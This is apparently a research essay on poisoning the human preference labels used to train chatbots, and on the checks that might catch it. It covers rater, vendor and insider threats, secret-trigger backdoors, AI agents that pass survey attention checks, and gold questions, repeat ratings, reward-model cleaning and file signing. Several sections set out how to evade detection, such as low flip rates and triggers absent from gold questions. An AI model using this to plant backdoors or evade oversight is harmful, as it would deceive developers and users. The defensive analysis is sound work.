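| Dataset and workforce | Pairs per rater | Dishonest raters needed for 5% | Share of one rater's labels needed for 250 |
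| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42,500 pairs, 40 raters | about 1,060 | 2 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 pairs, 40 raters | 25,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 pairs, 1,000 raters | 1,000 | 50 | 25% |

If an attack's success depends on the fraction of labels poisoned, hiring more raters is a good defence, because a lone attacker's share shrinks and a conspiracy has to recruit more people. If it depends on the number poisoned, hiring doesn't help. Each of the 1,000 raters can supply 250 poisoned pairs, so the developer faces 25 times as many potential attackers as with 40 raters. Giving more work to the same 40 raters is worse still, since an attacker could then supply those 250 pairs while labelling honestly 99% of the time.

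For a rater who only sets labels on common topics, the fraction of a topic's labels they must change is a better measure than the count, because the number of honest labels on that topic grows with the dataset. A rater who can write a secret trigger into prompts is closer to the case where the number of labels needed stays constant as the dataset grows, at least when the developer uses DPO and trains on every pair.

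PPO may dilute even a secret trigger, because a developer may use only a sample of its prompts. If the developer samples 40,000 prompts and the full dataset contains 250 with the trigger, the chatbot would get about 235 chances to learn the behaviour from a dataset of 42,500, but only about ten from a dataset of a million.

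## Checks on the people who rate

Vendors and developers check raters with test questions, second opinions, reviewers, activity statistics, identity documents and screen recordings. Most of these checks target people who are careless, unqualified or lying about who they are, but a malicious rater may be none of these. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* describes the same weakness in academic surveys, where researchers designed the safeguards for inattentive or confused participants rather than for people who deliberately adapt to them. Developers publish little about how well such checks work in preference labeling, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and other online piecework.

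### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer that a vendor mixes into a rater's ordinary work. Suppose a vendor gives each rater 20 gold questions with two options each and requires at least 16 correct answers. This test is excellent for catching careless raters. Someone who clicks at random passes about 0.6% of the time, because only 6,196 of the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers have at least 16 right. A careful rater who gives the expected answer 95% of the time passes 99.7% of the time.

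A test of 20 gold questions doesn't catch Rando and Tramèr's attacker, who mislabels only prompts that contain a secret trigger. The question writer doesn't know the trigger, so none of the questions contains it, and the attacker can get all 20 right by answering honestly. Adding more questions wouldn't help. A rater who flips a random 5% of labels is also likely to pass. If they would otherwise be right 95% of the time, their chance of passing drops only from 99.7% to about 96%.

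Gold questions catch a rater who flips every label, and they can catch one who flips labels only on a particular subject if the questions happen to cover it. But a usable gold question needs an answer that nearly all honest raters accept. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If honest raters matched the expected answers at that rate, only about a third of them would get at least 16 out of 20 right. Vendors therefore have to use clear-cut pairs, which reveal little about how a rater labels contested ones.

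### AI agents that pass as people

An AI agent can now pass many tests of whether a survey respondent is paying attention. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini that fills in surveys while posing as a person of a given age, income and education. Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks, the nearest survey equivalent of gold questions, 300 times each. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. A rating agent might do worse on the gold questions used in preference work, because they test judgement, while attention checks mostly test whether someone has read the instructions.

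Westwood also tested deliberate manipulation by adding one sentence that told the agent never to answer negatively about China. The share of answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. In a similar test with instructions to favour one US party, the agent still reported its assigned party affiliation accurately, but its answers to other political questions shifted heavily. Like the rater with a secret trigger, such an agent can pass a survey's accuracy checks while giving biased answers to the other questions.

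In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than going undetected on a survey platform over time. Companies such as Prolific keep a history of each account and look for patterns across many surveys, and Westwood's agent never had to build up a believable history. Westwood also withheld the agent's code, so others can't repeat the test. One author of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. The objection applies to preference labeling too, since a regular rater may work on the same project for months.

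*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) compared platforms using five tests that people rarely fail and AI agents often do, such as whether the respondent's typing looks human. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 8.6% to 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41% among workers from Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic found some of its raters. Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

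The researchers also invited experts to build agents that could evade detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew every test and could practise on them. That agent was slow, though, and cost $6.23 per survey, while each survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues find this reassuring because nobody could make money that way. Their reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who wants to influence the result, for whom 1,000 completed surveys would cost a net $5,230.

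The most effective single test measured typing, so it is of little use when a rater only clicks on the better of two responses. It would have typing to measure in a project like HelpSteer3, which asked raters to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Real people can also hand their work to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave Mechanical Turk workers a summarising task. They estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

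Both estimates are old, and people are more tempted to use AI when writing a summary than when clicking on a preference. More recent evidence is mixed. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. That is far above the 6% who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests on the same platform, but the two figures measure different things. Copying a question doesn't prove that someone used AI, and Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss people who use AI only for help with their answers.

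Raters who ask a chatbot which response is better probably don't intend to poison anything. But the follow-up study found that AI-assisted work was of high quality and unusually uniform. This would help such raters pass the usual checks, since they would do well on gold questions and tend to agree with others who used the same chatbot. Unlike random clicks, their errors would also be biased in the same direction. If 30% of raters relied on one chatbot, its developer's choices would influence nearly a third of the labels.

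### Repeat ratings

In a repeat rating, a second rater labels the same pair and should disagree more often with a rater who lies. Suppose honest raters disagree with each other 30% of the time, roughly as they did on InstructGPT. With only two options, an honest second rater will disagree with a flipped label 70% of the time. If a rater flips 5% of their labels, the second rater will disagree with 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 70%, or 32%, of that rater's labels.

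Chance alone could easily produce a difference of two percentage points in a small sample. The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically strays from the true one, and a difference of three standard errors is a common threshold for taking a result seriously. The number of repeat ratings at which the expected difference reaches that threshold is:

`n = 9 × 0.3 × 0.7 / (0.4 × f)² ≈ 11.8 / f²`

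Here f is the share of labels the rater flips. Halving f quadruples the number of repeat ratings needed:

| Share of labels flipped | Expected disagreement rate | Repeat ratings needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 70% | about 12 |
| 50% | 50% | about 47 |
| 20% | 38% | about 300 |
| 10% | 34% | about 1,200 |
| 5% | 32% | about 4,700 |

A rater who flips every label stands out within a morning's work, but one who flips 5% would go undetected in a dataset of 42,500 pairs shared by 40 raters, because each rater judges only about 1,060 pairs. Even with 4,700 repeat ratings, such a rater would fall below the detection threshold by chance about half the time.

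Honest raters also differ systematically. A rater who likes short answers more than most people do might disagree with colleagues 32% or 35% of the time for years. No number of repeat ratings can distinguish that rater from a saboteur by disagreement rate alone.

Deliberate errors are much harder to find on pairs where honest raters often disagree. If honest raters disagree 5% of the time, about 210 repeat ratings would be enough to notice a rater who flips 5% of labels. If they disagree 40% of the time, it would take about 21,600. Some working conditions increase honest disagreement by making raters guess. A Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, reposted in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reports that Google stopped letting contract raters skip prompts outside their expertise. One rater had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics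 with "no knowledge" of either.

The advantage of repeat ratings over gold questions is that the second rater may see the attacker's own prompts, including the trigger. Suppose a rater poisons 250 of 25,000 pairs, and second raters check a tenth of the work. They will see about 25 poisoned pairs and will probably reject the harmful answer in nearly all of them. But 2,500 repeat ratings normally produce about 750 disagreements, give or take 23, and the attack adds only about 18, which is too few to distinguish from normal variation. Someone who read the disagreements might still notice the same odd word in about 25 of them.

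Second opinions can also correct a label without identifying who mislabeled the pair. With three raters per pair, two honest raters outvote a liar whenever they agree with each other. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, the liar decides those. Most of these will be close calls, though, and on a pair like the bleach example the honest raters would almost always outvote the liar.

### Reviewers and rater statistics

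Many projects also have people who check finished work or settle disagreements. Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates AI answers for Google. One said that she compared two responses to a prompt, and other raters then judged the same case. If their ratings differed, they met to reach agreement, and in practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other". Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that more motivated people may sway the group.

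In a system like this, a malicious rater, who has more motivation than anyone, could talk an honest colleague into changing a correct label, and the final record would show two people in agreement. A developer could limit the damage by keeping the original independent ratings. It is uncertain how much GlobalLogic's work affects Google's models, since Google told the newspaper that the ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

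Reviewers who read a sample of the work can spot nonsense or a dangerous answer marked as better. They are less likely to catch a label that slightly favours one brand, because an honest rater might well have made the same choice. Reviewers also need time, and the former Scale AI manager who complained of too few people to pursue spammers evidently didn't have enough. If reviewers can overrule labels, their job is also attractive to an attacker. In a pool of 40 raters with two such reviewers, each reviewer decides the final labels for about half the data.

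Vendors also keep statistics on each rater, such as time per task, agreement with others and how often they pick the first response. These statistics are useful for finding people who rush. One GlobalLogic rater said her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and another said supervisors reprimanded her for working too slowly. Tracking speed this way may penalise the most careful raters, and a malicious rater who keeps pace and agrees with colleagues on ordinary tasks still looks like a good employee.

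Comparing statistics across accounts may work better against organised groups. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it uses "real-time behavioral signals", and an American student who works for the company told the reporters that it had begun banning many more people and investigating the rings that trade accounts. These signals can link accounts that one group controls, but they reveal little about a person who works alone with a single account. Researchers have also found that coordinated groups can skew the results of some statistical methods that crowdsourcing platforms use to judge workers.

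### Identity checks and screen monitoring

Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) for its raters allows the company and its contractors, such as the verification firm Persona, to collect selfies, government identity documents and video at sign-up and at regular intervals afterwards. Scale AI can keep the resulting data for up to two years after a rater last uses the service.

Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts and easier to trace a bad label to a person. A saboteur who signs up under their own name will still pass them. The checks also don't fully prevent the account sharing that AlgorithmWatch found, because a face scan shows only that the account holder was present during the scan.

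Screen monitoring can show more of what happens between face scans. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises a notice that Outlier published in August 2026. On some projects, a tool captures the rater's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. Automatic detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases because of a single image.

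Such a tool could catch a rater who has a chatbot open in another window, but it can't reveal a motive, because a screenshot of a rater choosing answer B looks the same whether or not the choice is sincere. Outlier deletes screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. A developer might notice a backdoor only months later, after training and releasing a model. By then Scale might still know who labeled the poisoned pair, but most of the screenshots of that work would be gone.

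### What stricter checks cost

Checking each of 40 raters with 4,700 repeat ratings would take 188,000 ratings. At the earlier assumptions of five minutes a pair and $20 an hour, these would cost about $313,000, adding nearly a fifth to the $1.67 million cost of the original labels in a dataset of a million pairs. The developer would still struggle to distinguish a rater who flips 5% of labels from one with unusual taste.

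Stricter tests also exclude honest people. Raising the pass mark on the gold questions from 16 to 18 would fail about 8% of raters who are right 95% of the time, and would not help catch an attacker who mislabels only triggered prompts. A vendor that dismisses everyone who often disagrees with the majority will get more uniform data but lose some sincere views that the developer wanted.

Checks on raters can also intrude on their privacy. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each complaint concerns one Outlier worker, and all five cover tracking software on workers' devices, repeated biometric checks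 through Persona, and requests for personal data that Scale allegedly never answered. In its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb says that Outlier has more than 900,000 workers and forces them through invasive verification to earn money.

No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and requires consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. However, Popular AI points out that Scale's notice about screen monitoring relies on the company's legitimate interests as the legal basis, not on workers' consent. Workers can refuse monitoring, but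 then they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

noyb alleges that Scale sends information about workers to LinkedIn, Facebook or TikTok. This does nothing obvious to protect labels, so Scale could stop without losing a defence. The French complaint also alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. These records might help find automated agents, since typing was Zhang and colleagues' best test for detecting them. A ruling against the biometric checks would weaken security more than one against either of the other practices, because the checks make it harder for one attacker to hold many accounts.

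Stored identity documents are also a target for thieves, as the Mercor breach suggests. If a vendor collects more of them to keep out impostors, a breach could give impostors more documents to use.

### One rater, a group, or the vendor itself

These checks mainly limit how much of their work a lone rater can falsify. Someone who flips half or more of their labels is easy to find, and three independent ratings per pair would correct most flips on clear-cut pairs even if nobody identified the rater. Where each pair gets only one rating, a rater who flips a few percent of their labels, or who writes triggers and labels everything else honestly, has a good chance of going unnoticed.

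Colluding raters can make themselves harder to detect by spreading the false labels among more people. To poison 5% of the data from a pool of 40, two raters would have to flip every label, and about a dozen repeat ratings each would expose them. Ten raters would have to flip only 20% of their labels each, which takes about 300 repeat ratings to detect, but the attacker would have to recruit a quarter of the workforce and trust all of them to stay quiet. Collusion gives little protection against randomly assigned second raters. If two of the 40 raters collude, the second rating comes from a colluder's partner only one time in 39. If 5% of a large pool colludes and three random raters judge each pair, the colluders hold a majority on only 0.7% of pairs.

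Random assignment helps only if the person doing the assigning is honest, so a dishonest vendor's own checks provide no protection. The developer has to run some checks itself, by slipping its own gold questions into the work it orders or buying second ratings elsewhere.

To test a vendor as a whole, a developer needs about 4,700 second ratings in total, rather than that many for each rater. This would cost around $7,800 for a dataset of any size. But the developer also has to know what rate of disagreement to expect, and a gap between two workforces can easily have an innocent cause, as with NVIDIA's two vendors for HelpSteer3. The test can also miss targeted fraud. If a vendor falsified all 5,000 labels on one subject in a dataset of a million pairs, overall disagreement would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. A dozen second ratings on that subject would expose the fraud, but the developer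 would have to know which subject to check.

These checks don't work against an insider or an intruder who alters files at the vendor or the developer, because neither has to rate any responses. If an employee flips 2,125 labels in the finished training file, each of those records will still carry the name of a verified rater who passed every test.

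## Checks on the data and the trained model

A developer can also look for poisoning regardless of who supplied the data, by examining the preference pairs, testing the finished chatbot, or comparing two copies of the same file. These checks matter most against vendors and insiders, who can bypass checks on raters.

### Filters for odd text

Text filters look for empty records, duplicates and phrases that turn up in many unrelated prompts. They work best on artificial triggers. For their backdoor, Rando and Tramèr put one secret word at the end of about 2,100 prompts, so the word would show up in a list of unusually common endings. The trigger "What do you think?" in *PoisonBench* is harder to spot because honest users write it too, and the angry messages in *GREAT* share no fixed phrase. Text filters can't find label flips.

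These filters also flag ordinary data. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version of HH-RLHF that leaves out 3,604 of about 76,000 training pairs because they were empty, repetitive, toxic or vague. Nobody suspects an attack on HH-RLHF, so the pairs such a filter flags are usually just poor data.

Safety data needs to include harmful prompts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF in which the user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses and the rejected one supplies an address. Deleting the pair because its prompt is harmful would discard a clear example of refusal. Deleting all such pairs would do the developer as much damage as if an attacker had removed them.

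A filter could instead look for harmful text in the *chosen* response, which is where Rando and Tramèr's attack puts it. But Anthropic's raters often had to choose between two bad answers. *Elephant in the Room* removed 903 of 2,307 harmlessness test pairs (39%) as toxic, and in the example it gives, even the chosen response is toxic. A developer might accept losing that much data, since rewarding the milder of two harmful answers trains the model poorly anyway. But the filter would not catch planted praise for a brand.

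### How noisy honest labels are

Several methods suggest that a quarter or more of HH-RLHF's labels are doubtful:

| Who or what disputes the label | Share disputed |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's researchers, on about 320 pairs | 37% |
| Ten reward models, on average | about 25% |
| The cleaning in *Elephant in the Room* | 29% |
| Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labeling errors | 39% |

*Elephant in the Room* marks 29% of the remaining training pairs as "Opposite", presumably because the cleaning reversed their original labels.

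Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders, then averaged the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher despite having been trained on the opposite label. The researchers also had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. Its labels matched 95.6% of the human labels in the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% where the gap was near zero, and 16.4% in the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but this pattern suggests that a strongly negative gap often marks a wrong label.

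The Cleanlab figure comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which also reports 6% for UltraFeedback, 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 48% for SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes. The SHP figure can't be a true error rate. If 48% of SHP's labels were unpredictable errors, even a perfect reward model would match only 52% of the labels, but Baumgärtner and colleagues' clean model matched 72.6%. Reward models match a similar share of HH-RLHF's labels, which fits an error rate of 25% to 29% better than one of 39%. Pan and colleagues treated each response as a separate example, so a good answer that narrowly lost to a better one may have looked like a mistake.

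Most of this noise comes from differences in judgment rather than carelessness. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had annotators re-examine a sample of HH-RLHF and studied the pairs they disagreed about. They attributed 28% of those disagreements to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria for a good answer, and 37% to different thresholds for the same criteria, which leaves 6% for everything else, including mistakes. Where the annotators agreed that both answers were bad, the original raters had still been forced to pick one. A "both are bad" option would remove some of this noise and make deliberately flipped labels easier to see.

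Noise also makes it harder to notice an attack from the reward model's overall performance. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models tolerate some random label flipping with no loss of performance. Scattered flips therefore do little damage, but the usual accuracy test doesn't detect them either.

### Using a reward model to find false labels

Suppose a developer checks a file of 42,500 pairs, 5% of them poisoned as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, using a reward model trained on other data that it trusts. Their clean model preferred the harmless answer in 73.3% of pairs with the trigger, so it would dispute about that share of the poisoned labels. Reward models matched only about 74% of the labels on ordinary pairs, so it would also dispute about 26% of the honest ones:

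| | Pairs | Disputed | Left if the developer deletes disputed pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 40,375 | about 10,500 | about 29,900 |
| Poisoned | 2,125 | about 1,560 | about 570 |

The check finds nearly three-quarters of the poisoned labels, but only one disputed label in eight is poisoned. Most disputed labels reflect ordinary differences of opinion.

Deleting all the disputed pairs would lower the poison rate from 5% to 1.9%, below 3%, the lowest rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor worked. It would also remove 28% of the data, and the remaining 570 poisoned pairs could still matter if the attack's success depends on their number rather than their share of the data. These figures are calculated from their published accuracies, and nobody tested the defence in that experiment.

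The check fails if the reward model has learned from the poisoned file. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned model scored the harmless answer higher in only 28.2% of triggered pairs. Its scores would therefore contradict the poisoned labels (28%) about as often as the honest ones (26%).

Flips without a trigger are easier to find because they conflict with the rest of the data. In the example of the singer's address, the refusal scored about nine points higher than the other answer. If someone flipped that label, the gap would be about minus nine, and the pair would be among the most suspicious in the dataset. But RankPoison flips pairs whose two answers get similar scores. On pairs like that, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed little more often than chance, so a disagreement is almost no evidence of a flip.

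### Removing doubtful pairs

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and had a separate reward model score its answers, with higher scores being better. These are some of the average scores:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
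| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs that most of six reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the labels of those pairs instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping halved the score. Yeh and Li read some of the disputed pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had vague prompts that no new label could fix, and that some of the original labels were right. Automatic flipping makes those correct labels false. It also lets the makers of the judging models change the labels in someone else's dataset.

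Yeh and Li used ordinary datasets, in which nobody knows for certain which labels are wrong. As they note, this meant they couldn't measure how many bad labels each method caught or how many good ones it removed. Researchers who plant the false labels themselves can measure both.

Several newer methods target honest mistakes. *PLC-DPO* (2026) corrects labels during training, and its noise tests swap up to 30% of the labels at random. Pan and colleagues propose leaving out examples whose labels contradict those of similar examples. That should work against scattered flipped labels, but if a vendor falsified every label on one subject, those labels would agree with each other and the method might keep them.

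Shi and colleagues used the same internal features for cleaning as for their attack. Removing the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest for safety raised the 3-billion-parameter reward model's safety score from 94.9 to 96.5, while removing a random 4% left it at 94.3. They cleaned only the ordinary data, but their formula suggests that the same cleaning would have removed the pairs they poisoned. A pair's rank depends on how much safer the chosen response is than the rejected one, so swapping the two reverses the sign. The pairs they flipped came from the top of the ranking and would have dropped to the bottom.

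This would work only if the developer calculated the ranking with a clean reward model. It could still be useful against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker could avoid the highest-ranked pairs, but the attack would then be much weaker, because random flips barely affected safety in these models.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tests trimming, a defence that deletes the highest-impact preference pairs, on deliberately poisoned data. The experiment flipped 48,000 of 160,000 SHP labels (30%), which the paper describes as a severe stress test. Drift is how far the trained model's choices moved from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no drift. When the attack flipped the highest-impact pairs, trimming reduced drift from 0.155 to 0.018, but this was about the easiest attack it could face because those are the pairs it deletes.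 Against an attack with a chosen target, adding trimming to a version of DPO with an extra penalty reduced drift by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118. With smaller attacks, the defence sometimes distorted the model more than the false labels did.

Neither of these attacks selects flips to exploit what remains after trimming, but the method's mathematical guarantee would, within its limits, cover an attack that did.

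### The UltraFeedback scoring error

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave each answer a score and a written critique. In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, sorted the preferred answers by score and read some of the top ones. They found that answers with a perfect 10 had highly negative critiques. The bug report *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023) explains that answers with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with a high score.

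Argilla traced the problem to about 2,000 examples, or roughly 3% of a dataset with over 60,000 prompts. The bug report came less than two months after UltraFeedback's paper, but Hugging Face's researchers had already used a version containing the error to train Zephyr, a popular open chatbot.

Argilla's staff noticed the error by reading examples and seeing that the critiques contradicted the scores. When they tried to automate the search, a program that judges the tone of text rated one critique as 99% positive, even though the critique told the model that it had "provided no output". Developers could check human labels in a similar way if the labels came with written reasons, as in HelpSteer3. But a deliberate attacker would have no reason to leave a contradiction.

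Some other odd-looking labels in UltraFeedback aren't errors. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that a widely used version reduces four scores to a single label. When the more helpful answer is the less safe one, that label has to favour either helpfulness or safety, and a second judge could reasonably disagree.

### Searching the chatbot for a backdoor

A developer can also test the finished chatbot for hidden triggers. One simple method is to add a candidate word to 100 harmful requests and compare the answers with those the chatbot gives without the word. If the word makes the answers much more harmful across many of the requests, it may be a trigger.

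Searching for a trigger is difficult mainly because there are so many candidates. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so testing each one on 100 requests would mean generating 3.2 million answers. There are about a billion possible two-token triggers. More efficient searches move towards promising candidates using the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the output. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, which its developer has.

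The developer can also start its search for a trigger with phrases from its own preference data, because a chatbot usually learns a trigger by seeing it there. This would miss the date backdoor in *PoisonBench*, which responded to years absent from the training data. The angry messages that trigger the backdoor in *GREAT* would also be hard to find with a word search. *GREAT* tested six defences against that backdoor, and none removed it.

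Finding a phrase that triggers harmful answers doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data, because some phrases also work on clean chatbots. The developer could retrain without the suspect data and see whether the phrase still works. A steady bias has no trigger phrase to search for, so testers have to think of the right brand or topic to ask about.

### Signed files and trusted copies

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. A vendor can calculate a hash of each file it delivers and sign the hash with a secret key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one label in the file changes. The developer checks the signature when the file arrives, stores the original file where nobody can edit it, and checks the hash again before training.

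Comparing the training file with a stored original is the best check against someone who edits data after the raters have finished. If an employee flips 2,125 labels, the comparison finds all of them, without the uncertainty of repeat ratings. The training file also differs from the original for legitimate reasons, such as the removal of duplicates. The developer therefore needs to keep the programs that made those changes, run them again on the original, and compare the result with the training file. The check fails if the same employee can also change the original or the programs.

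The same comparison shows whether a copy of an open dataset has been altered and what changed, but not why. Some changes are improvements, such as Argilla's corrections to errors in UltraFeedback. A version history helps by recording when each change was made and which account made it.

None of this helps if the data was false from the start. A dishonest vendor can sign its own false labels, and a signature on UltraFeedback would have confirmed only that its 2,000 wrong scores had not changed since publication.

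A more detailed record helps once a developer has found something suspicious. If it shows the vendor, batch and rater for every pair, the developer might discover that all 250 prompts with a strange word came from one delivery, remove that delivery and retrain. The record should also include the instructions the raters followed, in case someone tampered with those instead.

### Dividing the work

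Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another judge the responses, which would weaken an attack that uses a secret word. Suppose the prompt writer has two accomplices among 40 raters. If the developer assigns the pairs at random, the accomplices will judge one triggered prompt in 20. Honest raters will judge the other 19 and teach the model that the word makes no difference. But separating the roles doesn't stop raters from using a trigger that honest people already write, like "How" in *RLHFPoison*, and it doesn't help if a dishonest vendor employs both groups.

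A developer can also split up its sources, for example by getting reward-model data and fine-tuning data from different suppliers, as Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend. Training on answers scored by a fixed rule doesn't require preference labels, but *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* cites an attack on this kind of training in which untrusted computers generated the answers.

A developer who buys preference data from two vendors can make comparisons that neither vendor controls alone. Suppose each vendor supplies 400 pairs in which only one answer mentions a certain brand. One vendor's raters choose that answer 50% of the time, and the other's choose it 65% of the time. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is more than four standard errors. The developer wouldn't need to guess the brand in advance, because a program could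 run this test on 20,000 words, and at a threshold of four standard errors chance would produce only about one false alarm.

Honest differences between the vendors would cause more false alarms than chance would. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that the preferences people express when rating answers separately can contradict those they express when ranking them against each other in about 60% of cases. The two vendors would therefore need the same instructions and the same mix of prompts, and even then a gap between their results would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove fraud.

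### Which attackers these checks would catch

The entries for file comparisons follow from how those comparisons work. The other entries are inferences from the experiments above, which didn't test these checks against these attackers.

| Attacker | Most promising check | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | Comparison with another vendor's labels or a trusted reward model | Small changes, or changes on a subject the other vendor didn't cover |
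| Insider | Comparison of the training file with a protected original | Changes by someone who also controls the original |
| Contributor who alters a copy of an open dataset | Comparison with the publisher's version | Nothing, if the publisher's version is available and sound |
| Contributor whose data was false from the start | Word counts and several independent reward models | Natural-looking answers that promote a plausible view |
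| Product user | Removal of near-duplicate prompts, and tests of the chatbot's behaviour | Varied votes for something honest users also like |

A vendor is harder to catch than an insider because the developer has no honest version of the vendor's labels to compare them with, and so has to judge the labels by themselves.

Whether these checks would catch an attack by users depends on what the users want the chatbot to learn. A duplicate filter would probably find the repetitive prompts about the invented "wag" in *LLM Hypnosis*, but it could miss votes for insecure code, which could be spread across many ordinary programming questions. A developer would be more likely to catch that attack by checking the code the trained chatbot writes for security flaws. This check would also reveal the problem if users had voted for the insecure code sincerely.
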